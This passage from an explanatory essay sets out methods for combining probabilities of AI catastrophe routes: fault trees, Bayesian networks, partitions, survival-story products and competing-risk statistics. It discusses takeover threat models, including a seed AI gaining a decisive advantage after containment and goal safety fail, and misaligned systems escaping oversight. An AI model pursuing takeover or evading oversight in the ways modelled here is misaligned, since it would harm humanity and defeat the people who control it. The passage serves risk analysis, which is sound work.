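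The sum would still be 29% too high if the theft were rarer, because the relative error depends on how likely the attacks are to succeed once the theft has happened. This matters for AI risk because some arguments hold that a superintelligent system with bad goals, if anyone built one, would have several ways to cause a catastrophe and a good chance of succeeding at each. Adding up the probabilities of those ways will overstate the risk considerably, even if such a system is very unlikely to exist.

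A fault tree's total can also be too low. Engineers usually calculate the probability of a cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its events, which assumes that the events are independent. For the two pumps, this gives 5% × 5% = 0.25%. But if both pumps run on one power supply that has a 2% chance of failing, the probability that both fail is at least 2%, eight times the calculated figure. Vesely and colleagues warn that when every cut set needs two or more failures, dependencies like this can put the true risk far above the calculated one. The assurance that errors are on the high side therefore applies only to adding cut sets, not to multiplying probabilities within them.

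Modern software can avoid the approximation by using a binary decision diagram, which takes the basic events one at a time and branches on whether each occurs. In the example, no catastrophe occurs without a theft. The branch with a theft and a successful pathogen attack ends in catastrophe and has a probability of 5%. If the pathogen attack fails, the grid attack may still succeed, which adds 10% × 50% × 40% = 2%. No future follows two branches, so adding their probabilities gives exactly 7%. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this method useful when a model contains many events with high probabilities, as models of AI catastrophe often do.

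### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply fault trees to a takeover by a superintelligent system. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence, a process known as takeoff. The top event is a major global catastrophe, and it requires two things, joined by an AND gate. The system must gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and it must then act unsafely. Each of these in turn requires three conditions:

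- **Decisive advantage:** superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and attempts to contain it fail.
- **Unsafe actions:** human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail, the system does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from causing harm.

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Lower in the tree, Barrett and Baum set out alternative ways a condition could come about. They consider three approaches to making the AI's goals safe: mathematical proofs before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways, joined by an OR gate: developers may not attempt it, the theory may be wrong, the implementation may contain an error, an adversary may interfere, or something else may go wrong. A further OR gate divides each of these into failure before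 takeoff and failure during it, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events.

Some of the 30 basic events could have the same cause. For instance, a rogue developer might sabotage both the proofs and the training, and would appear in the tree under two different approaches. An analyst who gave every event an independent probability would miss this.

For other parts of the tree, Barrett and Baum do not know which gate is correct. One diagram lists four safety measures that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and any other measure. If one working measure is enough, the defence fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be AND. It should be OR if the system needs all four, because any single failure then defeats the defence. Barrett and Baum label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest that analysts could run the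 model both ways, perhaps with a probability for each version. The choice of gate can change the result far more than any correction for overlap. If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, the defence fails with a probability of 0.8% under an AND gate and 76% under an OR gate.

The model treats each event as either true or false and assigns no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought many of the values were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The tree can therefore show what a takeover would require, but not how probable a takeover is overall.

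Barrett and Baum's model also covers only one route. To calculate the total risk, an analyst would have to place it under an OR gate alongside misuse, war and other routes, and some events would then belong to more than one branch. For example, the adversary in the model could be a rival project, and its sabotage might also appear in the misuse branch. The branches would also need a common definition of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control to a superintelligent system is not a catastrophe in itself, whereas many estimates of existential risk include a permanent loss of control.

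### How a Bayesian network computes the total

The gates in a standard fault tree work well when one event is strictly necessary or sufficient for another, but often an event only makes another more likely. For example, stolen weights would help someone make a pathogen, but that person might succeed without them. A Bayesian network can represent this kind of influence. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

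Suppose that without a theft, the pathogen route still has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe and the grid route a 2% chance. The network has an arrow from the theft to each route. The total probability is the average of the chance of at least one catastrophe with a theft and the chance without one, weighted by how likely a theft is.

| Situation | Probability | Pathogen | Grid | At least one |
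|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen | 10% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Weights not stolen | 90% | 1% | 2% | 2.98% |
| **Overall** | | **5.9%** | **5.8%** | **9.7%** |

Adding the two routes would give 11.7%. The network arrives at the lower figure without a separate estimate of the overlap.

This network needs five probabilities: one for the theft and two for each route. If a pandemic would also make a grid catastrophe more likely, for example because engineers fall ill, the modeller adds an arrow from the pathogen route to the grid route. The grid route then needs four probabilities, one for each combination of theft and pandemic, and the whole network needs seven, as many as the inclusion-exclusion formula needs for three events. A Bayesian network requires fewer probabilities only if the modeller leaves out some arrows, which means assuming that some events do not directly affect others.

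With more events, limiting the direct causes of each can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed. Ten yes-or-no events require 1,023 numbers if any of them may depend on any combination of the others, but at most 35 if each has no more than two direct causes. But a single event with ten direct causes needs 1,024 numbers by itself. Experts would have to supply most of these numbers, including probabilities for combinations of events that nobody has seen.

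*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this growth among the main limitations of Bayesian networks, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts. It also notes that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. For instance, an AI race may increase the risk of war while fear of war speeds up the race. A modeller can represent this loop by giving each year its own copy of both events, but each copy adds more probabilities to estimate.

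### What current AI risk models do

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It focuses on catastrophic misuse, through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of loss of control. It reports that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection.

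The effect of this assumption depends on whether an attack needs all of its steps or only one of them. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each of two steps succeeds 50% of the time if the model is strong and 10% of the time if it is weak. Each step then has an average success rate of 30%.

| | If the steps were independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed | 9% | 13% |
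| At least one step succeeds | 51% | 47% |

Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance that every step in a chain succeeds and overestimates the chance that at least one of several alternatives does. A model with both chains and alternatives could err in either direction.

Correcting for this takes many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that 5 parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and 10 parameters have 45. Modelling the links can also introduce new quantities that are too uncertain for the added detail to help, which Jackson and colleagues treat as a reason to keep models small.

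Small models leave scenarios out, though, because there are so many that any project has to select a few. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore in effect produce lower bounds on the risk. This is reasonable for a model that handles overlap correctly, but a sum of overlapping scenarios can be too high even when the list is incomplete. If a model included only the two theft routes, and an unforeseen scenario added one percentage point to the true risk, the true total would be 8%, but the modelled routes would still add up to 9%.

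The paper compares two current approaches. One is a scenario-based method that Malcolm Murray, who also co-wrote the workshop paper, published with colleagues in 2025. Analysts sort risks by features such as the attacker, target and means of attack, then pick representative scenarios. For each one, they estimate how often someone starts such an attack, how likely the whole chain of steps is to succeed, and how much harm would result. They start from historical data and ask experts, or language models playing the part of experts, how much AI changes each number. A computer then draws repeatedly from the range of estimates to produce results such as a range for the expected damage per year.

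Expected damage is easier to combine across scenarios than probability. If one type of attack causes $10 million of damage in an average year and another causes $6 million, together they cause $16 million, even if the same gang tends to carry out both. Double counting arises only when an analyst enters the same loss under two scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe no check for this in Murray's method. Sorting scenarios by attacker, target and means would keep many of them apart, but an attack that uses both a stolen password and a software flaw could still fit two.

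In a companion paper, also from 2025, Chloé Touzet and colleagues compare fault trees, Bayesian networks and other established techniques and consider how to adapt them to advanced AI. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, the paper recommends firm guarantees against outcomes that are never acceptable, and probabilities for the remaining risks. The summary mentions no rule for combining scenarios and no safeguard against overlap.

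The other approach, by Krystal Jackson and several co-authors, uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether AI-enabled cyber threats exceed a level of risk that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. The network includes defensive measures as well as the causes of attacks. Such a network can count a shared cause once if the modeller includes the scenarios that share it in the same network.

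Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) aim for much broader coverage in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors using their framework work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of society it could harm. For each item, they develop scenarios and rate the severity and likelihood of each in broad bands. A report card then aggregates the estimates from all the scenarios.

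The framework's categories overlap by design, because strict boundaries might cause assessors to miss risks that arise from combinations. For example, an AI-assisted pathogen could fall under planning ability, knowledge of biology, access to laboratory equipment and harm to human bodies. Wisakanto and colleagues also let assessors map scenarios to broader types of risk, such as failures of infrastructure or government, partly because they think a single overall figure hides too much. Anyone who added up the probabilities for these types would count a scenario twice if it mapped to two of them.

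Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks as an optional step for scenarios that depend on each other. They also advise teams whose members disagree to use the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. The broad bands may hide a modest overlap, since a band can span a factor of ten. But four copies of the pathogen scenario would quadruple its contribution to a sum, so an assessor who wants a total has to merge them first.

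## Dividing the outcomes into cases that cannot overlap

A forecaster can also avoid overlap by using a partition, which divides the possible futures into cases so that each future belongs to exactly one. One case is "no catastrophe", and the total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the others, with no overlap to subtract.

Few ready-made lists of AI risks work this way. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collect 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. They observe that many taxonomies try to cover everything and let one risk fall into several categories, while others are simpler but leave risks out. A forecaster adding probabilities will therefore usually have to build a partition, and there are at least four ways to do so.

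### Listing combinations and ranking routes

The most thorough method treats every combination of routes as a separate case. In the earlier example, the forecaster adds "no catastrophe" to the seven cells, from "takeover only" to "all three", to form a partition of eight. This method gives no route priority, and the forecaster can use the case probabilities to calculate all the others, such as the chance of exactly two catastrophes. But, as with the inclusion-exclusion formula, each new route roughly doubles the number of estimates needed.

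Ranking the routes takes only one estimate per route. The forecaster puts them in order and counts each one only in futures where no higher-ranked route leads to catastrophe. Suppose takeover (A) ranks above misuse (B), and misuse above war (C). Every future with a takeover catastrophe counts as takeover, whatever else happens, which gives 12%. Futures with a misuse catastrophe but no takeover count as misuse, which gives 8% − 3% = 5%. Futures in which war is the only catastrophe count as war, which gives 3.5%. The total is 20.5%, the same as the inclusion-exclusion formula gives.

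Other rankings give the same total but different figures for the routes:

| Ranking | Takeover | Misuse | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, misuse, war | 12% | 5% | 3.5% | **20.5%** |
| War, misuse, takeover | 8.5% | 6% | 6% | **20.5%** |
| Misuse, war, takeover | 8.5% | 8% | 4% | **20.5%** |

The ranking only determines which route a future with several catastrophes is counted under, so it can't change the total. But takeover looks more than twice as likely as misuse in the top row and barely more likely in the bottom row, even though all three rows describe the same beliefs. Each route's probability therefore depends partly on the choice of ranking, and readers can't interpret it without knowing which ranking was used.

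This matters when someone uses the figures to set priorities. The top row lists misuse at 5%, which is neither the probability of a misuse catastrophe (8%) nor the amount by which preventing all misuse, with nothing else changed, would lower the total (3.5 points). Only the highest-ranked route keeps its full probability, and only the lowest-ranked route's figure equals the amount by which preventing it would lower the total. A forecaster can choose any ranking that suits the purpose, such as ranking by severity, or by time, which counts each future under the catastrophe that comes first.

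A forecaster can also start from conditional probabilities and multiply. If 88% of futures have no takeover catastrophe, and 5.7% of those have a misuse catastrophe, then the chance of a misuse catastrophe without a takeover catastrophe is 5.7% of 88%, or 5%. Adding the conditional figures without multiplying would give 12% + 5.7% + 4.2% = 21.9%, which is too high. Multiplying with the overall probabilities of 8% and 6% instead of the conditional ones would give 23.9%, the same total as for independent routes.

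### Writing exclusions into the definitions

A forecaster can also include the ranking in the definitions. The question about misuse then becomes "How likely is a misuse catastrophe in a future without a takeover catastrophe?" This is useful when different people estimate different routes, because each question contains its own exclusions. A 2020 survey of researchers used exclusions in its scenarios.

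*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, distinguishes risks driven by an AI system's own actions, risks from people whom AI makes more capable, and risks from the interaction of people, institutions and technology. It warns that these categories overlap. But it separates acute catastrophe from a gradual loss of human agency that happens without one, so those two outcomes cannot overlap. If a gradual loss ends in an acute catastrophe, that future counts only once, as an acute catastrophe.

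Only one of any two routes should exclude the other. If the definition of each route in the example excluded the other two, the estimates would be 8.5%, 3.5% and 3.5%, which add up to 15.5%. The total would leave out the 5% of futures with more than one catastrophe. This can easily happen when someone tries to define pure cases. For example, "misuse of an aligned system" and "a misaligned system acting without human help" both leave out terrorists who use a misaligned system to make a pathogen. Exclusions also have to apply to whole futures, not just single systems, because one future can contain both an aligned system that someone misuses and a misaligned one.

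### Sorting with yes-or-no questions

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies society-scale harm caused by AI using a decision tree, a series of five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. The first "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question | Type if the answer is "no" | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many firms interact and cause the 2010 "flash crash" |
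| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious, because they then accept more of its suggestions |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps using a profitable system despite employees' concerns about harm to users |
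| Are they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Someone adapts delivery-drone software to carry explosives |

If all five answers are "yes", the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation, such as mass killing by armed drones in a war.

Critch and Russell call the tree exhaustive because each question has only two possible answers, so every harm must fall into one of the types. They compare the tree to fault tree analysis, but the comparison is loose because several events below an OR gate in a fault tree can happen together, whereas a harm in the decision tree follows only one branch. They also note that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but useless, for example if it sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. In a forum post announcing the paper, Critch (2023) hoped it would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks.

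The tree is complete largely because it includes Type 1. Types 2 to 6 require creators with identifiable expectations and intentions, which may not exist when many organisations build systems that interact. Critch and Russell therefore describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other types are not exhaustive. They illustrate it with a story about automated companies that increasingly trade with each other, until they need no human input and deplete the farmland, water and oxygen that people depend on.

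The tree works less well for a system that is both misused and misaligned. In the earlier example, terrorists ask for a pathogen to attack one city and get one that spreads around the world. If one company created the system and expected it to have a major impact, the type of catastrophe depends on whether the company also expected a substantial risk. If it did not, the catastrophe is Type 3, which is where Critch and Russell discuss alignment. If it did and went ahead anyway, the catastrophe is Type 4. The terrorists' intentions don't matter in either case, because the tree's questions are about creators and the terrorists are users.

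However, Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 covers technology that falls into the wrong hands, as in the drone example. If the terrorists modified the system, a forecaster might count them as its creators and choose Type 5. If they repurposed a research prototype in a way nobody expected, the case also fits Type 2. The tree gives a single answer only after the forecaster decides who the creators are, and none of the five questions settles that.

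The question about expected risk can also be hard to answer. Critch and Russell mention a 2023 statement, signed by leading scientists and AI executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If signing it counts as expecting a substantial risk, many accidents with those executives' systems move from Type 3 to Type 4, but they may stay in Type 3 if the question is about the risk expected from the particular product. A forecaster has to predict what the creators will believe as well as what their system will do.

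A forecaster can't convert probabilities for the six types into probabilities for misalignment and misuse, because misaligned objectives appear both in the Type 1 story about automated companies and in the discussion of Type 3. To separate misalignment from misuse, the forecaster could add the question "Did the system pursue a goal nobody intended?" at the end of every branch, which would produce twelve cases.

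Even then, the tree would classify individual harms, but calculating a total risk requires classifying whole futures. In the earlier example of a future with a pathogen in 2035 and a takeover in 2070, the two catastrophes are classified separately and can fall under different types. To avoid counting such a future twice, the forecaster needs another rule, such as classifying each future by its deadliest catastrophe. Critch and Russell assign no probabilities because they aim to reveal risks and find ways to reduce them.

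### Dividing the ways humanity survives

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, divide up the good outcomes instead. They consider the next few thousand years and count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They describe four ways to avoid this:

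- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

These stories can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Cappelen and colleagues deal with this by ranking the stories. They estimate the chance that the technical plateau fails, then the chance that the cultural plateau fails if the technical one has failed, and so on. Multiplying the four chances gives the probability that humanity is destroyed.

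They compare this to being stranded on an island that two companies might each send a boat to. If both boats come, you could credit your survival to the company whose boat you took, or to both. How much the second company adds to your chance of rescue depends on how likely it is to send a boat if the first does not.

The paper calculates the result for five imaginary people. The percentage for each story is the chance that the story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

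| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | **0.01%** |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | **6.25%** |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | **21.6%** |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | **47.88%** |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | **65.61%** |

The alignment fan's result, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Disagreements about single stories compound, so the pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Someone who gives every story a chance between 5% and 25% gets a result between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower end, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

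Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's view unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue in part that anyone who gives the two plateaus at most an 80% chance of saving humanity must accept at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would then have at least a 75% chance of succeeding.

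### Are the conditional estimates right?

The multiplication handles overlap correctly only if each estimate takes the earlier failures into account. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist's 50% estimate for oversight does not. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which will not work if alignment has failed. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives the two kinds equal weight. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of success after alignment fails, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi also considers a third kind of oversight, banning powerful AI, which can't work if the cultural plateau has failed. With three equally likely kinds, oversight's chance of success falls to about 17% and the risk rises to 10.4%.

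The general point is sound, but the exact figures depend on how Grossi divides oversight. If there were ten equally likely methods and only one needed aligned AI, the same reasoning would give oversight a 45% chance and put the total risk at 6.9%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle behind the equal weights is controversial.

The way an earlier story fails can also affect the probability of a later one. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban, funding for AI research dries up, and a powerful system later emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Methods of oversight would then be out of date. A forecaster who estimates the chance that oversight works "if the cultural plateau fails" has to consider both failed bans and futures in which nobody tried to impose one.

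Misuse is also easy to overlook. If an obedient system helps terrorists destroy humanity, the alignment story has failed, because the system's goals did not prevent the destruction. A forecaster who considers only whether systems will do what people want would overestimate the chance that the alignment story holds.

### The objection that the stories are incomplete

In the commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung objects that humanity might survive in a way not on the list. Dung's example is a future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control. The others might stop any system that tried to take control, so none of them destroys humanity. This future does not fit the plateau or alignment stories, and it fits the oversight story poorly because people are not doing the overseeing. If the estimates leave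 out such futures, the calculated risk is too high.

Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. The traditional method, which lists ways AI could destroy humanity, gives a lower bound because it may miss some of them. Dung suggests using both methods. To avoid double counting in the traditional method, he suggests making the probability of each destruction story conditional, as Cappelen and colleagues do for survival stories, before adding the probabilities up. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

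In a reply published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their model gives an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add a fifth story for futures with many powerful systems. But they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare their method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be surprising if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it. They also describe their four stories as one useful way to divide the future, and don't claim it is the only correct one.

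The party analogy is weaker than it looks, because people have missed many parties but nobody has yet lived through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. The concession also affects the paper's main conclusion, because an upper bound can't by itself show that a risk is at least 5%. For the moderate optimist, a fifth story with a 20% chance of success would lower the risk from 6.25% to 5%. The alignment fan's 21.6% is more robust, since a fifth story would need a 77% chance of success to lower it to 5%.

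The bound also applies only to destruction by extremely powerful AI. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh points out that a technical plateau might not save humanity from the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes, since widespread use of weaker AI could cause them too. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weaker systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems were evidently powerful enough to destroy humanity.

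That answer keeps the definitions consistent but makes the probability of a technical plateau harder to estimate, since a plateau now requires more than a halt to progress. The reply acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out a route to catastrophe, in which the United States and China fight a nuclear war because of a race to build AI, without either ever developing a powerful system. The total risk of AI catastrophe could therefore be higher than the supposed upper bound.

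### The residual category

Cases that exclude each other prevent double counting, but they may not cover every catastrophe. A partition therefore needs a residual category for everything the named cases leave out. In the example with takeover, misuse and war, suppose another 1.5% of futures contain a catastrophe that none of these routes causes. Including them raises the total risk from 20.5% to 22%.

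Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding "other survival stories" to their list. Dung replies that this makes the list logically complete but doesn't improve the estimate, because nobody can judge the probability of a group of scenarios without a concrete idea of what it contains. Broadening an existing category has the same problem. The oversight category could be defined to include futures with many rival AI systems, but a forecaster who never thought about those futures will still give it too low a probability.

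Grossi shows how much a guess about the residual can matter. If the moderate optimist gives "other survival stories" a 50% chance, the risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If that category instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the category a probability or even a range, and that any estimate of the total should be conditional on it. History is little help, since people often fail to foresee how a technology will develop. Bell Laboratories, for example, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for it in telephony.

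Grossi is right that the residual makes a precise total impossible, but the total can still be bounded. If the other four estimates are correct, the risk stays between 0% and 6.25% whatever chance the moderate optimist gives to other survival stories. Likewise, a forecaster who adds up catastrophes can report the total for the named routes as a minimum and state separately how much the residual might add.

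Philosophers of science face the same problem when they assign probabilities to competing theories, because the true theory may be one nobody has thought of. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, include a "catch-all hypothesis" for such theories and represent it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the old catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. A forecaster can treat a newly described route to catastrophe the same way. If the residual is 1.5% and the new route accounts for 1 percentage point of it, the residual falls to 0.5% and the total stays at 22%. The total should rise only if the new route makes the forecaster think the original 1.5% was too low.

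People tend to assign too little probability to the residual category. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) studied fault trees with some branches removed. Participants should have moved all of the missing branches' probability to "all other", but they moved only part of it. A forecaster who names three routes to AI catastrophe and adds "other" may therefore still get too low a total.

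The number of named cases also affects people's answers. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people's estimates are biased towards giving every listed case the same probability, and suggests that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related experiments, also found support for this effect, but found it more nuanced and more dependent on context than expected.

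This bias can change the total as well as the figures for the routes. If each case starts with an equal share of the probability, the cases "takeover", "misuse", "war", "other catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" put the risk at 80%. Using only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" puts it at 50%, and using four survival stories and one case for destruction puts it at 20%. Forecasters adjust these starting points, often by a great deal, but if they adjust too little, dividing either catastrophe or survival more finely will raise its total probability.

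## Counting only the catastrophe that comes first

Ranking routes by time counts each future only under the catastrophe that comes first. Medical statisticians have worked out this method in detail for competing risks such as causes of death, where someone who dies of cancer can no longer die of a heart attack.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 heart failure patients from Ontario hospitals for five years. Of these, 5,970 (36.8%) died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 (26.1%) died of something else, so 62.9% died in total. But the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way to calculate survival, put the risk of cardiovascular death at 43.0%. It treats a patient who died of cancer as if they had only lost contact with the researchers and still faced the same cardiovascular risk as everyone else. The 43.0% estimates how many patients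 would have died of cardiovascular causes if nothing else could have killed them.

### Rates and the two probabilities

The same distinction applies to routes to AI catastrophe. A forecaster needs three quantities for each route:

- **Yearly rate:** how often the route leads to catastrophe per year, among futures that have had no catastrophe so far.
- **First-event chance:** the probability that the route leads to the first catastrophe within a given period.
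- **Only-risk chance:** the probability that the route leads to catastrophe within that period if no other route could.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing AI companies, a catastrophe rate of 1% a month adds up to 12% over a year, but the probability of a catastrophe in that year is only about 11%. The probability is lower because futures that have a catastrophe in March can't have their first one in April. For a constant rate, the probability is 1 − e^(−rate × time), where e is about 2.718.

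Suppose takeover has a constant yearly rate of 2%, misuse 1% and war 0.5%, and the forecast covers 20 years.

| Route | Yearly rate | First-event chance | Only-risk chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 2% | 28.8% | 33.0% |
| Misuse | 1% | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| War | 0.5% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| **Sum** | **3.5%** | **50.3%** | **60.6%** |

The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.035 × 20) = 50.3%. To divide it among the routes, note that takeover contributes 2 of the 3.5 percentage points every year, so it causes 2/3.5, or 57.1%, of all first catastrophes. In general:

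First-event chance = (route's rate ÷ sum of the rates) × total risk

For takeover this gives 57.1% × 50.3% = 28.8%. The routes' shares add up to 100%, so their first-event chances add up to exactly the total risk. (The rounded figures in the table add up to 50.4%.)

The only-risk chance uses only the route's own rate, which for takeover gives 1 − e^(−0.02 × 20) = 33.0%. This is higher than 28.8% because it includes futures in which a catastrophe from misuse or war would have come before the takeover. Adding the three only-risk chances overstates the total by more than ten percentage points. The formula for independent routes gives the correct total, 1 − (0.670 × 0.819 × 0.905) = 50.3%.

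### When the rates change over time

Constant rates simplify the arithmetic but describe some routes poorly. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes state risks, which build up as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which spike around a single transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, while the creation of the first superintelligent system is a step risk. In Gan's main scenario, the final stretch of AI development lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the accumulated rate falls in the last three months, so the average monthly rate in those months is about 15 times the average over the first 15.

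If the rates change over time, the forecaster can calculate each route's chance of causing the first catastrophe in short time steps. At each step, a route's rate applies only to the futures that have had no catastrophe yet. The results still add up to the total chance of catastrophe, since every future with a catastrophe has one that came first.

Timing affects how the total divides among the risks. Suppose takeover is impossible for the first ten years and then has a yearly rate of 4%. Its chance of happening if it were the only risk is still 33.0%, and the total is still 50.3%, but its chance of coming first falls from 28.8% to 26.5%. The chance of coming first rises from 14.4% to 15.9% for misuse and from 7.2% to 8.0% for war, because takeover can't happen before them in the first ten years.

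The blogger Scott Alexander made an informal version of this argument in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Researchers in a survey had given roughly equal probabilities to several AI scenarios. Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank above superintelligence, partly because people could kill us before the more futuristic dangers arrive. The argument is sound for first-event chances, though even there the ten-year delay in the example changes the chance of takeover by little more than two points. A later start does not change an only-risk chance if the rate catches up by the end of the period.

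### Reading a published estimate

A statement such as "there is a 30% chance of AI takeover by 2100" can have either meaning. The forecaster may have allowed for a war or an engineered pandemic destroying civilisation first, or may have assumed that no such catastrophe would come before a takeover. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call the first the risk without "elimination of competing events" and the second the risk with it.

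Surveys sometimes use both readings. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. A separate question about the automation of all occupations had no such condition, and the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues name the condition as one possible reason for the gap, along with differences in how people understood "tasks" and "occupations". Müller and Bostrom had used the same condition about a decade earlier in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

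The same survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within 100 years, again without the condition that no major disruption occurs. A forecaster who builds a takeover estimate from the 2047 date and adds it to answers from the extinction question would be mixing conditional and unconditional probabilities. The date applies only to futures without a major disruption, so the forecaster first has to multiply the takeover estimate by the chance that no such disruption occurs.

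First-event chances can be added, but only-risk chances have to be combined with the formula for independent routes, which works only if the routes are independent. Using that formula on the first-event chances in the example gives 43.4%, about seven points too low, because it subtracts overlaps that the forecaster has already removed.

The two sums are nearly equal when the rates are low and the period is short. With rates a tenth as high, the first-event chances over 20 years add up to 6.8% and the only-risk chances to 6.9%. With the original rates over 100 years, the sums are 97% and 189%.

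Ignoring deaths from other causes can also distort comparisons between groups. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) compared Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein with similar people from the general population. The Kaplan–Meier method put the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death at 30.7% for the patients and 23.2% for the comparison group. Allowing for deaths from other causes lowered these figures to 23.5% and 20.2%. The gap shrank from 7.5 to 3.3 percentage points because many more of the patients died of something else first.

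The chance that a given catastrophe comes first can also fall because another has become more likely. If the yearly rate of misuse rises from 1% to 3%, the chance that takeover comes first drops from 28.8% to 24.3%, although takeover is no less dangerous. Young and colleagues give an extreme medical example in which a drug appears to protect patients from prostate cancer because it causes them all to die of heart disease. They suggest also reporting the effect on the competing event. For AI forecasts, this means publishing the figures for all the routes together.

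A change in the implied rate sometimes suggests competing events. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, derives yearly risks from a forecasting tournament. Subject experts gave median probabilities of 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100 that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. With the formula above, these medians imply a rate of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050, but only 0.05% a year afterwards. The drop could mean that the experts expected better defences, which Clancy thinks advanced AI could provide, or that some expected civilisation to end before the later decades, or both.

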